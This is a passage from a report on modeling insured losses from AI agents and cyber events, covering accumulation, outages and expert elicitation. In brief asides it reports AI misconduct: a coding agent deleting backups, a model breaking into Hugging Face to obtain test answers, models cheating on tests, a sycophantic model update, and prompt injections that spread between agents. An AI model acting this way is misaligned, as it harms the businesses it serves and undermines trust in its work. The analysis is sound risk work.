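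Laux and colleagues give no frequencies or losses for any of these events, so an insurer could use the framework for the first step of a catastrophe model but would have to supply the rest. They also explain that finding the affected clients will be difficult, because an outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for. The use matters because a company that drafts emails with Claude could manage without it for a week, while one whose agents process every order might not manage for a day.

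Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that G7 finance ministers approved drills for attacks using the most capable AI models. The planned scenarios resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers already model. Such drills can reduce the severity of an attack by improving the response, but they don't show how often attacks will happen.

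### A faulty update to a widely used model

The imaginary insurer with 1,000 policies and $5 million in premiums could build its own scenario. Suppose an AI provider releases a faulty update to a popular model. Some clients' agents overwrite live records before the provider withdraws the update, and every client using the model then switches its agents off for three days. Most of the numbers below are invented. The last column shows how a real insurer could obtain each one today.

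| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an update in a year | 1% | Guessed |
| Clients whose agents can change live records | 600 of 1,000 | Measured, by questionnaire |
| Share of those using the faulty model | 27% | Borrowed, from market shares |
| Share of users whose records the agents damage | 25% | Borrowed, from a survey about malware |
| Share of damaged clients without a usable backup | 10% | Guessed |
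| Cost of restoring records | $40,000 with a backup, $1 million without | Borrowed, from past data losses |
| Time without agents | 3 days | Guessed |
| Income lost per client per day | $10,000 | Measured, from clients' accounts |
| Deductible for restoring records | $25,000 | Measured, from the policy |
| Waiting period for lost income | 8 hours | Measured, from the policy |

Trout and colleagues use a figure of 80% for the share of deployments that three companies supply, and dividing it equally among the three gives the 27%. Each company offers several models, so one faulty update might reach fewer clients. The 25% comes from a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts by CyberCube and Munich Re. According to Tech Monitor, most thought that severe malware could infect a quarter of the world's systems. Malware is a poor match for a faulty update, which arrives through a channel that clients trust,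 but there is no better figure to use.

About 160 clients use the faulty model, and agents damage records at 40 of them. Thirty-six have backups, and the insurer pays each $15,000 after the deductible. The other four receive $975,000 each. Restoring records costs the insurer about $4.4 million. All 160 clients also lose income for 72 hours, and the policy covers 64 of those hours, which adds $4.3 million. The total is $8.7 million, or 174% of a year's premiums. At a 1% yearly probability, the event adds $87,000 to the average annual loss.

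Changing the guesses and borrowed figures shows how fragile the result is:

| Change | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| None | $8.7 million |
| Agents damage records at all 160 clients | $22 million |
| Half of the damaged clients have no usable backup | $24 million |
| Both of these changes | $83 million |
| Clients have no agents for three weeks | $38 million |
| Policies cover only losses caused by an intruder | $0 |

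The assumption that backups fail 10% of the time deserves the most attention. That rate may be reasonable for separate accidents, but a faulty update could lead many agents to make the same mistake. If that mistake included deleting backups, as a coding agent did at PocketOS, many backups would be lost at once. Researchers could not detect this risk by collecting more data on ordinary backup failures.

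The last row may be the hardest to resolve before a claim is made. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes research by the policy institute RAND, which found that most insurers had not stated a position on AI losses. An insurer whose policies don't address AI losses could calculate the damage correctly and still not know whether it had to pay.

If the insurer added this event to its capital model with only a small spread around $8.7 million, as in the procedure Grewal and Cartagena describe, it would exclude most of the outcomes in the table. Entering several versions with separate probabilities would be better. For example, if the $8.7 million version had a probability of 0.9% and the $83 million version 0.1%, the average annual loss from the event would be about $161,000, with slightly more than half coming from the worse version.

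The most useful questions for the insurer to ask clients are whether they test new models before using them, whether they can switch to another provider, and whether their agents can reach the backups. Laux and colleagues warn that questionnaire answers soon go out of date, so the insurer would need to ask more than once a year or observe clients' systems with their permission. Information about clients would not improve the 1% estimate, because that depends on how often providers release faulty updates and how quickly they catch them.

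### Events that nobody listed

A simulation never produces an event that is missing from its catalog, however many years it simulates. Suppose the insurer in the three-event example had overlooked a fourth event with a 0.5% probability and a $600 million loss. The insurer could not detect the omission from the model's output. The true average annual loss would be $9 million instead of the model's estimate of $6 million, and the true 1-in-100-year loss would be $600 million instead of $200 million.

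Guy Carpenter and CyberCube write that the September 11, 2001 attacks were far beyond what any earlier view of terrorism risk had suggested. The losses fell on several types of insurance at once, and unclear coverage made them worse. The NotPetya malware had a similar effect on a smaller scale in 2017. It cost insurers an estimated $3 billion or more, most of it probably under policies that were not written for cyber risk. A model limited to cyber policies, like the one in the 2019 study, would have missed most of that loss even if its catalog had included the attack.

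Modelers can also miss an event by putting its parts in separate categories. Until 2019, insurers largely treated ransomware and cloud outages as different scenarios. In July of that year, a ransomware attack on iNSYNQ, which provided virtual desktops through the cloud, caused a cloud outage. AI catalogs could have the same problem. CyberCube puts bad decisions by agents in one family and failures of shared models in another, but the faulty update above belongs in both.

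The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it is to complete a list of scenarios in advance. Laux and colleagues include it as an example of a bad automated decision, but they wrote after it happened. A modeler working a year earlier might have listed a criminal who used an agent to break into Hugging Face, or an agent that damaged its owner's systems. It would have taken more imagination to list a developer's own model breaking into another company to get test answers.

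Insurers can allow for missing events by adding a loading, which Wilkins recommends setting separately for risks outside the model. A 25% loading on the $6 million average would be $1.5 million, equivalent to one unlisted $300 million event with a 0.5% probability. Expressing the loading as an event makes it easier to debate. An underwriter who thinks agents could plausibly cause two such events would need a 50% loading.

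An insurer can also start from the size of a loss and leave the cause open. Grewal and Cartagena suggest comparing the modeled losses with the most an insurer could lose. For the imaginary insurer, that maximum is $5 billion, the sum of its policy limits, while the worst version of the faulty update costs $83 million. The insurer could ask how likely it is that any single cause would cost 100 clients $1 million each. The answer would still be a judgment, but it wouldn't depend on someone having thought of the faulty update.

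## Shared dependencies and accumulated losses

The faulty update in the last example cost the insurer $8.7 million because about 160 of its clients used the same model. Accumulation analysis looks for such overlaps before they cause losses. Property insurers do this with ordinary maps because, as *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (Risk Management Solutions, 2016) points out, they know that one earthquake won't damage buildings in both Japan and California. Distance doesn't protect companies that share a supplier, so insurers covering cyber risk or AI agents have to map suppliers instead.

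### Mapping suppliers

The simplest method, which needs no map, is to add up the limits on all the insurer's policies and assume that one event could use up every one of them. For the imaginary insurer with 1,000 policies and a $5 million limit on each, the total is $5 billion. Risk Management Solutions notes that an insurer has to plan for this total if it can't estimate its probable maximum loss, which restricts how much cover it can sell.

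The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2021) describes ways to get a more realistic figure. The insurer can start from market shares. If a technology company has 20% of its market, about 200 of the 1,000 clients probably use it, and their limits add up to $1 billion. With more effort, the insurer can record which suppliers each client uses and add up the limits exposed to each supplier that several clients share. The table shows five invented clients.

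| Client | Limit | Model provider | Cloud host | Agent tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $5 million | Provider 1 | Cloud X | Tool T |
| Law firm | $5 million | Provider 1 | Cloud Y | Tool T |
| Clinic | $1 million | Provider 2 | Cloud X | Tool T |
| Bank | $10 million | Provider 2 | Cloud X | None |
| Printer | $2 million | Provider 3 | Cloud Y | Tool U |

Cloud X is the largest accumulation, at $16 million. The exposure to Tool T is $11 million, from the retailer, the law firm and the clinic. The exposure to Provider 2 is also $11 million, from the clinic and the bank, and the exposure to Provider 1 is $10 million. If Provider 1 runs its model on Cloud X, the law firm depends on Cloud X too, even though its own systems are on Cloud Y. The exposure to Cloud X then rises to $21 million, out of $23 million for all five clients. Adding up the figures for different suppliers would count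 some exposure twice, because the bank's $10 million is included in both Provider 2 and Cloud X.

The last step is to estimate how many of the exposed clients would claim, and how much. If clients with half of the $21 million in limits claimed after an outage at Cloud X, and each used a tenth of its limit, the outage would cost the insurer about $1 million. The insurer can find the limits in its policies and ask clients to name their main suppliers, but the half and the tenth are estimates, and changing them can affect the result more than any correction to the map.

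Some companies that sell supplier data hire ethical hackers to map corporate networks, and others read job advertisements to see what software the jobs require. The Academy found in 2021 that many small companies were still missing from these databases, so an insurer might have to estimate their suppliers from market shares.

### Why selling more policies does not help

Insurers usually make their results steadier by selling more policies, because a bad year for one client tends to be an ordinary year for the others. Xu and colleagues show that this fails when there is a common cause. In their model, clients' losses are independent in an ordinary year, with a mean of m per client. With probability q, a common cause raises the mean to M for every client. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

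q(1 − q)(M − m)²

The number of policies does not appear in this formula, so selling more of them cannot reduce the variance below that amount.

Suppose 1,000 clients lose $10,000 each in an ordinary year and $500,000 each in a common-cause year, which has a 1% chance. The expected yearly loss is

0.99 × $10 million + 0.01 × $500 million = $14.9 million

No single year would cost $14.9 million, however. Most years would cost $10 million, and about one in 100 would cost $500 million.

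If each client instead had an independent 1% chance of losing $500,000, the expected loss would still be $14.9 million. But about ten clients would lose that amount in a typical year, and the 1-in-200-year total would be only about $19 million. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy in both cases.

| Policies | Separate causes | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,900 | $48,800 |
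| 1,000 | $1,500 | $48,800 |
| 10,000 | $490 | $48,800 |

An insurer with 10,000 of these policies would lose $5 billion in a common-cause year.

The insurer probably couldn't detect this risk from its own claims, because there is a 90% chance that the common cause would not occur in ten years. If it set its prices from those years, it would expect to lose $10,000 per policy. To reach a 60% loss ratio, it would charge about $16,700 per policy, or $16.7 million in all. A year with the common cause would then cost the insurer 30 times what it collected in premiums.

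Spreading clients across providers reduces the loss from a single failure. With four providers, 250 clients each, and an independent 1% chance of failure at each provider, the expected loss is again $14.9 million. The chance that at least one provider fails in a year rises to 3.9%, but a single failure costs $132.5 million instead of $500 million. This protection disappears if all four providers can fail for the same reason.

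### What the CrowdStrike outage tested

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. According to Actuarial Review, the update supplied 21 input fields where the software expected 20. The outage was an unusually good test of accumulation analysis because one supplier caused losses at many companies on the same day.

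The market-share method would have greatly overestimated how many clients the CrowdStrike outage affected. S&P Global reports an estimate that CrowdStrike had 20% of its market, which implies 200 affected clients out of 1,000. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimates that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, or fewer than ten in 1,000.

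CrowdStrike's customers were probably much larger than the average policyholder. According to Fortune (2024), the company had nearly 24,000 enterprise customers, including nearly 60% of the Fortune 500. An insurer should therefore measure exposure by policy limits as well as by number of clients. If 990 small clients have $1 million limits and ten large ones have $100 million limits, a supplier that serves only the large ones reaches 1% of the clients but about half of the total limits.

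Several companies estimated the insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage within weeks. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) put the total loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. Reinsurance News reported an estimate by Coalition, and Carrier Management (2024) reported one by the insurer-survey unit of Verisk, a data company.

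| Source of estimate | Insured loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber policies worldwide |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Cyber insurance worldwide |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Coalition | $270 million or less, up to $960 million | US cyber policyholders, before coverage limits |
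| Verisk | At least $250 million | Standalone and blended cyber policies |

Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that, nearly a year later, people in the industry described the financial impact as negligible. That fits the low estimates better than the high ones, because $1.5 billion would have been about 10% of annual global cyber premiums. But "negligible" is too vague to show which of the lower estimates was right.

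Coalition's model gave an estimate of $960 million, which fell to $270 million with a lower share of systems affected. Coalition's chief executive said that share was probably the least credible assumption. Insurers could look up who CrowdStrike's customers were, but not how many of each customer's computers had crashed.

The short duration also kept claims down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 90 minutes, and 90% of systems were working again 19 hours later, according to figures that CyberCube cites. Cyber policies typically cover lost income only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. With an 8-hour waiting period, a company that recovered in 10 hours could claim for two hours, while one that took twice as long could claim for 12 hours, six times as much.

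CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single loss in about 20 years of standalone cyber insurance, but it was still far smaller than the extreme events in CyberCube's model. The outage is therefore a test of how well insurers can find the affected clients, but it provides little evidence about the losses that determine how much capital insurers need.

### Cloud outages

On October 20, 2025, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) tried to update the same data at once and caused a widespread outage. CyberCube used its modeling tool to estimate that the outage affected more than 2,000 large organizations and possibly 70,000 in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. CyberCube put the insured loss between $38 million and $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reports that the loss was likely about $40 million.

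That is less than $600 for each of the 70,000 organizations, so nearly all presumably claimed nothing. Waiting periods again explain much of the difference. CyberCube timed the disruption at 15 to 16 hours, while Actuarial Review gives a maximum of 12. A client with an 8-hour waiting period could claim for four hours of a 12-hour outage or eight hours of a 16-hour outage, while a client with a 24-hour waiting period could not claim for either.

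Nine days after the AWS outage, a mistaken configuration change at Microsoft disrupted its Azure cloud service. The reported errors were different, though an insurer might suspect a common cause because the two companies have roughly half of the cloud market between them. Even if large outages happened independently, four times a year on average, another would follow within nine days about 9% of the time.

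*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a denser cluster in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link, but the outages may still have been linked indirectly. Organizations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patching can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Pressure to patch quickly could affect many companies at once, and a map of their suppliers would not show it.

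Losses from unrelated outages can still add up. Actuaries call smaller catastrophes like these "kitty cats". An insurer that expects an average of one a year has about a 26% chance of two or more in a given year, even if they are independent.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

A theft in August 2025 is a closer precedent for AI agents. Drift, a chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on company websites. Many companies had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, and it held access tokens that let it in without a password. Hackers stole the tokens and used them to copy records from the companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations might have been exposed.

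The hackers reached Salesforce customers' records through Drift, without breaking into Salesforce itself. An insurer that mapped only its clients' largest suppliers would have recorded Salesforce but missed Drift, and one that treated every Salesforce customer as exposed would have greatly overstated the loss. The hackers also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, so the damage could spread beyond the accounts that Drift could reach. For agents, an insurer's map needs to include connections, such as which tool holds a key to which database.

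Waiting periods offer no protection against this kind of loss, because a company has to investigate a theft and notify its customers however long the thieves were inside.

### Exposure in policies that never mention it

An insurer can map all its cyber policies and still miss most of its exposure to cyber losses, because its other policies may cover them too. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data at companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under "all risks" property policies, whose premiums had not allowed for malware. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, but New Jersey courts ruled for Merck.

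The year before NotPetya, Risk Management Solutions warned of silent exposure in all-risks policies. Pain writes that one cyber event can produce claims under several kinds of policy. Suppose 27% of the imaginary insurer's 1,000 cyber clients use the same AI provider, and half of those 270 clients also hold a $20 million property or liability policy from the insurer. The cyber limits exposed to that provider are 270 × $5 million, or $1.35 billion. The limits on the other policies are 135 × $20 million, or $2.7 billion. If those other policies neither name nor exclude AI losses, counting only the cyber policies would miss two-thirds of the insurer's total exposure to the provider.

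The gap could be even larger in practice, since Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is silent. They add that insurers' portfolio managers often don't know their exposure to AI because they haven't asked clients about it. This makes silent coverage a serious problem, but it also means the 90% figure can only be rough.

Insurers that name a risk do not necessarily limit their exposure to it. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* reports that cyber policies generally contain few restrictions on losses from events that hit many companies, because insurers fear losing business to competitors with broader terms.

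### What AI agents share

Trout and colleagues list several ways in which one fault could affect many companies' agents. Most have caused only small losses or have only been demonstrated by researchers.

| What agents share | What could go wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A bad update, or the sudden withdrawal of a model | In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made a model too eager to agree with users |
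| Cloud host | An outage across a region | AWS and Azure in October 2025 |
| Application or tool | A flaw in one widely used product | Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked data from every customer's agents |
| Protocol | A flaw in a common standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools | Demonstrations |
| Contact with other agents | Malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent | Demonstrations |

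The figure of more than 80% for the three largest model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It describes the market for companies' access to models, so it may not match the providers' share of agents, and it is even less likely to match their share of an insurer's limits. CrowdStrike's market share was misleading for the same reason.

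The number of clients that one provider's failure would affect also depends on how the combined share of about 80% is split among the three. If each had about 27%, a failure at one would affect about 270 of 1,000 clients. If the shares were 50%, 20% and 10%, a failure at the largest would affect 500.

Parametrix suggests that insurers spread their clients across industries that use different suppliers. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, hit every airline in the Fortune 500 but relatively few software companies. Spreading clients this way would help less with agents if the same three providers dominate every industry. The three cloud companies that host most agents also serve a wide range of industries, and Trout and colleagues put their combined share of the cloud market at roughly 60%.

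Some common causes don't involve a supplier. For example, a single court ruling that makes companies liable for their agents' mistakes could raise the expected cost of thousands of policies on the same day.

### Agents that affect each other

Two companies with no supplier in common can still suffer losses from the same incident if their agents exchange messages. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that tell an agent to pass the same instructions on to other agents. How far such an attack would spread depends mainly on R, the average number of other agents that each hijacked agent hijacks in turn.

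If each hijacked agent hijacks, on average, fewer than one other agent (R below 1), the attack dies out. An attack that starts with one hijacked agent then hijacks an average of 1/(1 − R) agents in total, including the first, which is 5 if R is 0.8 and 20 if R is 0.95. When R is above 1, the attack can reach a large share of all agents. If agents contact each other at random and R is 1.5, an attack that takes hold would eventually hijack about 58% of them.

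A small rise in contact between agents could therefore turn a handful of claims into thousands. Nobody has measured R for real businesses, and it probably varies widely. An agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents all day has far more chances to pass on an attack than one that reads only its owner's files. An insurer could at least ask clients how often their agents read messages from other companies' agents.

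Agents can also influence each other without an attacker. In the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute described earlier, later agents found and used accounts that another agent had left on GitHub. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents received the same scam. Each correctly judged it to be fake, but they took each other's agreement as confirmation and didn't check independently. They were right that time, but this provides less protection than two separate checks.

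Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time. Insurers will probably wait some time for a reliable estimate of R.

### Whether different models fail together

Spreading clients across providers reduces the risk from an outage or a bad update at one of them. It helps less if different models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each obey 1 in 100 malicious emails. If their failures were independent, about 1 in 10,000 emails would fool both. If half of the emails that fool one model also fool the other, 1 in 200 fool both, which is 50 times as many.

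*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were also highly correlated across providers.

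The 60% is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong. The email example requires the chance that one model fails when the other does, so an insurer can't use the 60% there. As with the multiple-choice tests described earlier, a model's answers are also only a rough guide to its actions. But the finding is evidence against assuming that models from different companies fail independently, especially since businesses tend to use the more capable ones.

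Irregular's tests also suggest that different models can fail in the same situation, since models from several developers attacked the same real website. But the cheating rates Gray Swan reported ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models, so models that share a failure can still have very different overall failure rates.

An insurer could measure the overlap directly by sending the same 10,000 test attacks to the models its clients use and counting how many succeed against both models in each pair. The test would cost little compared with the losses at stake, but it could understate the overlap, because attackers who knew which models were common could look for attacks that work on all of them.

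### Backups and fast repairs

Trout and colleagues write that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. Switching to it can prevent much of the loss from an outage, but less of the loss from a harmful action. In the faulty-update example, if every client had switched to another model within the 8-hour waiting period, the insurer would have saved the $4.3 million for lost income but still owed the $4.4 million for restoring records.

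Backups could also fail under the extra demand. If three providers had equal shares and one went down, each of the others would have to handle 50% more work. Trout and colleagues note that cloud companies have a good record of withstanding such shocks, but model providers do not yet have one. They recommend shared systems that redirect traffic between providers before another overloads.

Fast updates have a similar drawback. Developers replace much of the software behind agents every few months, which gives an undiscovered flaw less time to cause losses at many companies, but automatic updates also let the CrowdStrike fault reach so many computers at once. A provider can get most of the benefit with less risk by releasing an update in stages. If the faulty model in the example had gone to 5% of users first, and the provider had caught the problem there, the update would have reached 8 of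 the insurer's clients instead of 160 and caused a loss of about $440,000 instead of $8.7 million.

Insurers now deal with accumulation mostly by excluding large provider outages and keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. To cover more, they would need to know how many agents depend on each model, cloud host and tool, and how much traffic passes between agents. Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks these figures systematically.

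### How often a shared supplier fails

Even a perfect map of shared dependencies would show only which clients one event could hit together, not how likely that event is. In the common-cause example, the bad year costs $500 million whether its probability is 0.1% or 2%, but the expected yearly loss is $10.5 million at 0.1% and $19.8 million at 2%. Like a stress scenario, the $500 million figure can help an insurer decide how much exposure to accept from one supplier, but the insurer also needs the probability to decide what to charge.

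Providers' own records could help estimate how often updates go wrong. If a provider had released 200 updates and withdrawn four of them, the estimated chance of a bad update would be 2% per release. A provider that released 20 a year would then withdraw one about every two and a half years. But withdrawals would include updates like the one that made OpenAI's model too agreeable, which didn't delete any databases. The share of bad updates that would cause serious losses is still a matter of judgment, because no provider has had enough bad updates to calculate it.

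## Structured expert judgement

An insurer that has to guess the yearly chance of the faulty model update in the earlier scenario can at least ask several people who know the technology. Structured elicitation makes it harder for the most confident person to determine the estimate.

### How an elicitation works

The organizer starts by writing questions that can be read only one way. "How likely is an AI agent catastrophe?" is too vague, because two experts who agree on every fact could still disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. A better question is "What is the probability that, during 2027, a model provider releases an update that makes customers' agents delete or overwrite live records at 100 or more companies?"

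Each expert answers privately first, so that nobody follows a senior colleague. Experts also give ranges, because an insurer needs to know whether "1%" means "0.8% to 1.2%" or "somewhere below 10%". In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a common procedure, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how likely the range is to contain the truth. The procedure's designers argue that this helps experts judge their own confidence more accurately, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the AI safety organization SaferAI.

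The organizer then shows the group everyone's answers and reasons. The experts discuss them and revise their estimates, and the organizer combines the revised estimates. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War. In a traditional Delphi study, experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. In IDEA, the experts can talk to each other, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree.

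### Combining estimates that differ by a factor of 100

Three experts put the yearly chance of the faulty update at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by three:

(0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.7%

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.1% × 1% × 10%)^(1/3) = 1%

With an insured loss of $8.7 million, the expected yearly loss is $322,000 using the first average and $87,000 using the second. The experts' answers are the same in both cases, so the choice of average alone changes the result by a factor of 3.7.

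An insurer that thinks one of the three experts is right, but has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean, because the one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10% accounts for most of the expected loss. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are estimating the same thing in the same way and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

A single extreme estimate can distort either average. Removing the highest estimate lowers the arithmetic mean from 3.7% to 0.55%, so one alarmist can determine the price. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. It would fall from 1% to 0.22% if the lowest estimate were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, and to zero if any expert answered zero.

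The insurer should also keep the three answers on file, because later experience can change how much weight each deserves. Ten years without a faulty update would be quite likely if the true chance were 0.1% or 1%, but only 35% likely if it were 10%. An insurer that began with equal weights would then reduce the weight on the highest answer from a third to 16%, and the combined estimate would fall from 3.7% to 2.0%.

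Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can make the combined range too narrow. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that an insurer will see 1 to 3 agent incidents next year, and another is 90% sure of 10 to 30. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5.5 to 16.5, which is much narrower than the span of the two ranges and includes values that both experts think unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a range of about 1 to 30. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging endpoints produces overconfident ranges, which failed a standard statistical test of accuracy in 18 of 33 expert studies.

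### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights treat a careful expert and a careless one alike. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988, experts also answer calibration questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the organizer knows the answers or will learn them later. Each expert gets two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's stated ranges match how often the true values fall inside them. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are compared with a spread-out distribution that covers everyone's answers. Then

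weight ∝ accuracy × informativeness

and an expert whose accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight at all. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

The table applies a simplified version to the three experts, using invented answers to ten calibration questions. Accuracy here is the chance that someone whose 90% ranges each had a 90% chance of containing the true value would miss at least as many true values as the expert did.

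| Estimate | True values missed | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 0.000009 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1 of 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 14% |

The weighted average is 2.3%, which gives an expected yearly loss of $196,000. The first expert gave the narrowest ranges but gets no credit for them, because an accurate expert would be very unlikely to miss seven of ten. Accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands, while informativeness scores differ much less, so accuracy usually determines the weights.

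### Do performance weights work?

Experts' estimates need checking. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

It is harder to show that weighting fixes the problem. In an earlier set of 45 studies, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which almost guaranteed performance weighting some advantage.

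Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test on the 33 later studies, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. They set the weights using 80% of a study's questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 1 time in 1,000.

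The score in this test is accuracy times informativeness. On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones but only about 75% as accurate, so all of the gain in score came from narrower ranges. That is a mixed result for an insurer, because a range that is too narrow leads it to hold too little capital. Performance weighting looks more encouraging for central estimates. In a separate analysis of older studies, with 75 million test predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time. An insurer could reasonably take its central estimate from performance weights and check the range against equal weights.

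Cooke invented the method, and other researchers have been less positive about it. One analysis of 40 earlier studies found no significant difference between the method and equal weights. It held out one question at a time for testing. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair because holding out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Their own results include a study in which equal weights performed better regardless of the share of questions used to set the experts' weights. All of these tests use calibration questions because the answers to the questions that prompted a study rarely become known.

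### Terrorism models after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, most US commercial insurance policies covered terrorism automatically because insurers assumed the risk was very low, according to Chia (2016), a consultant at the catastrophe modeling company AIR. The attacks cost insurers about $44 billion in 2016 dollars. Within about a year, AIR, RMS and a third company had released terrorism models, although they had few past attacks to learn from. *Meeting Terror Risk Modeling Challenge* (PropertyCasualty360, 2002) explains that a modeler needed the number of attacks per year, the types of target and weapon, and the specific target.

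AIR used a Delphi panel of counterterrorism specialists who had worked for agencies such as the FBI and the CIA. As Chia describes the 2016 version, the panel worked through the steps a successful plot requires and estimated the frequency and severity of different attacks. AIR used these estimates to select more than 41,000 targets from a list of about 300,000 and to simulate 500,000 years of attacks.

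RMS combined expert judgment with game theory, the mathematics of opponents who respond to each other, as Insurance Journal (2002) reported. An earthquake doesn't look for the weakest building in a city, but a terrorist may. Woo, in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, explains how the model could allow for this. Experts rank cities into tiers (C) and types of target into classes (T) by how attractive they are to attackers. If attackers avoid well-defended targets and vary their choices, the probability P of choosing a target follows

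log P = a − b₁C − b₂T

With base-10 logarithms and a b₁ of 0.3, each step down the city ranking halves the probability. The experts supply the rankings, and the modeler estimates b₁ and b₂ from past attacks, using judgment where data are sparse. Because the best targets are also the best defended, the formula gives them less probability than their attractiveness alone would suggest.

Woo also allowed for the way security tightens after an attack and then relaxes. If major attacks succeed only when security is relaxed, at a rate of U a year, and tight security relaxes at a rate of V a year, the long-run frequency is

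UV / (U + V)

If U is 0.5 and V is 0.25, an attack comes after an average of two years of relaxed security, and security then stays tight for four years, so there is one attack every six years on average. If security stayed tight for eight years, there would be one every ten. Hijackings of AI agents could follow a similar cycle if companies restrict their agents after a widely reported attack and loosen the restrictions later.

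Critics doubted that anyone could estimate the inputs. Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that when AIR put Washington, DC in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator complained that such models were inherently unreliable because they used too little data to quantify human behavior. Thirteen years after the attacks, the finance magazine CFO quoted the insurance economist Robert Hartwig telling Congress that estimating attack frequency accurately was extremely difficult and often impossible.

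### When attackers respond to defenses

Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even well-calibrated experts can give misleading probabilities, because an attack depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker can also make an estimate wrong by responding to it. If experts rank five possible attacks and the attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, those two become the least likely.

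Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In one of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A defender who assumes the attacker will choose B spends the whole budget on defending against it, which cuts the deaths from a successful B attack from 1 million to 100,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker would switch to A, which has no defense. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget so that either attack would kill 200,000 people if it succeeded saves an expected 576,000.

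Brown and Cox therefore recommend listing the probabilities that are consistent with what the attacker might know, then choosing the defense with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases.

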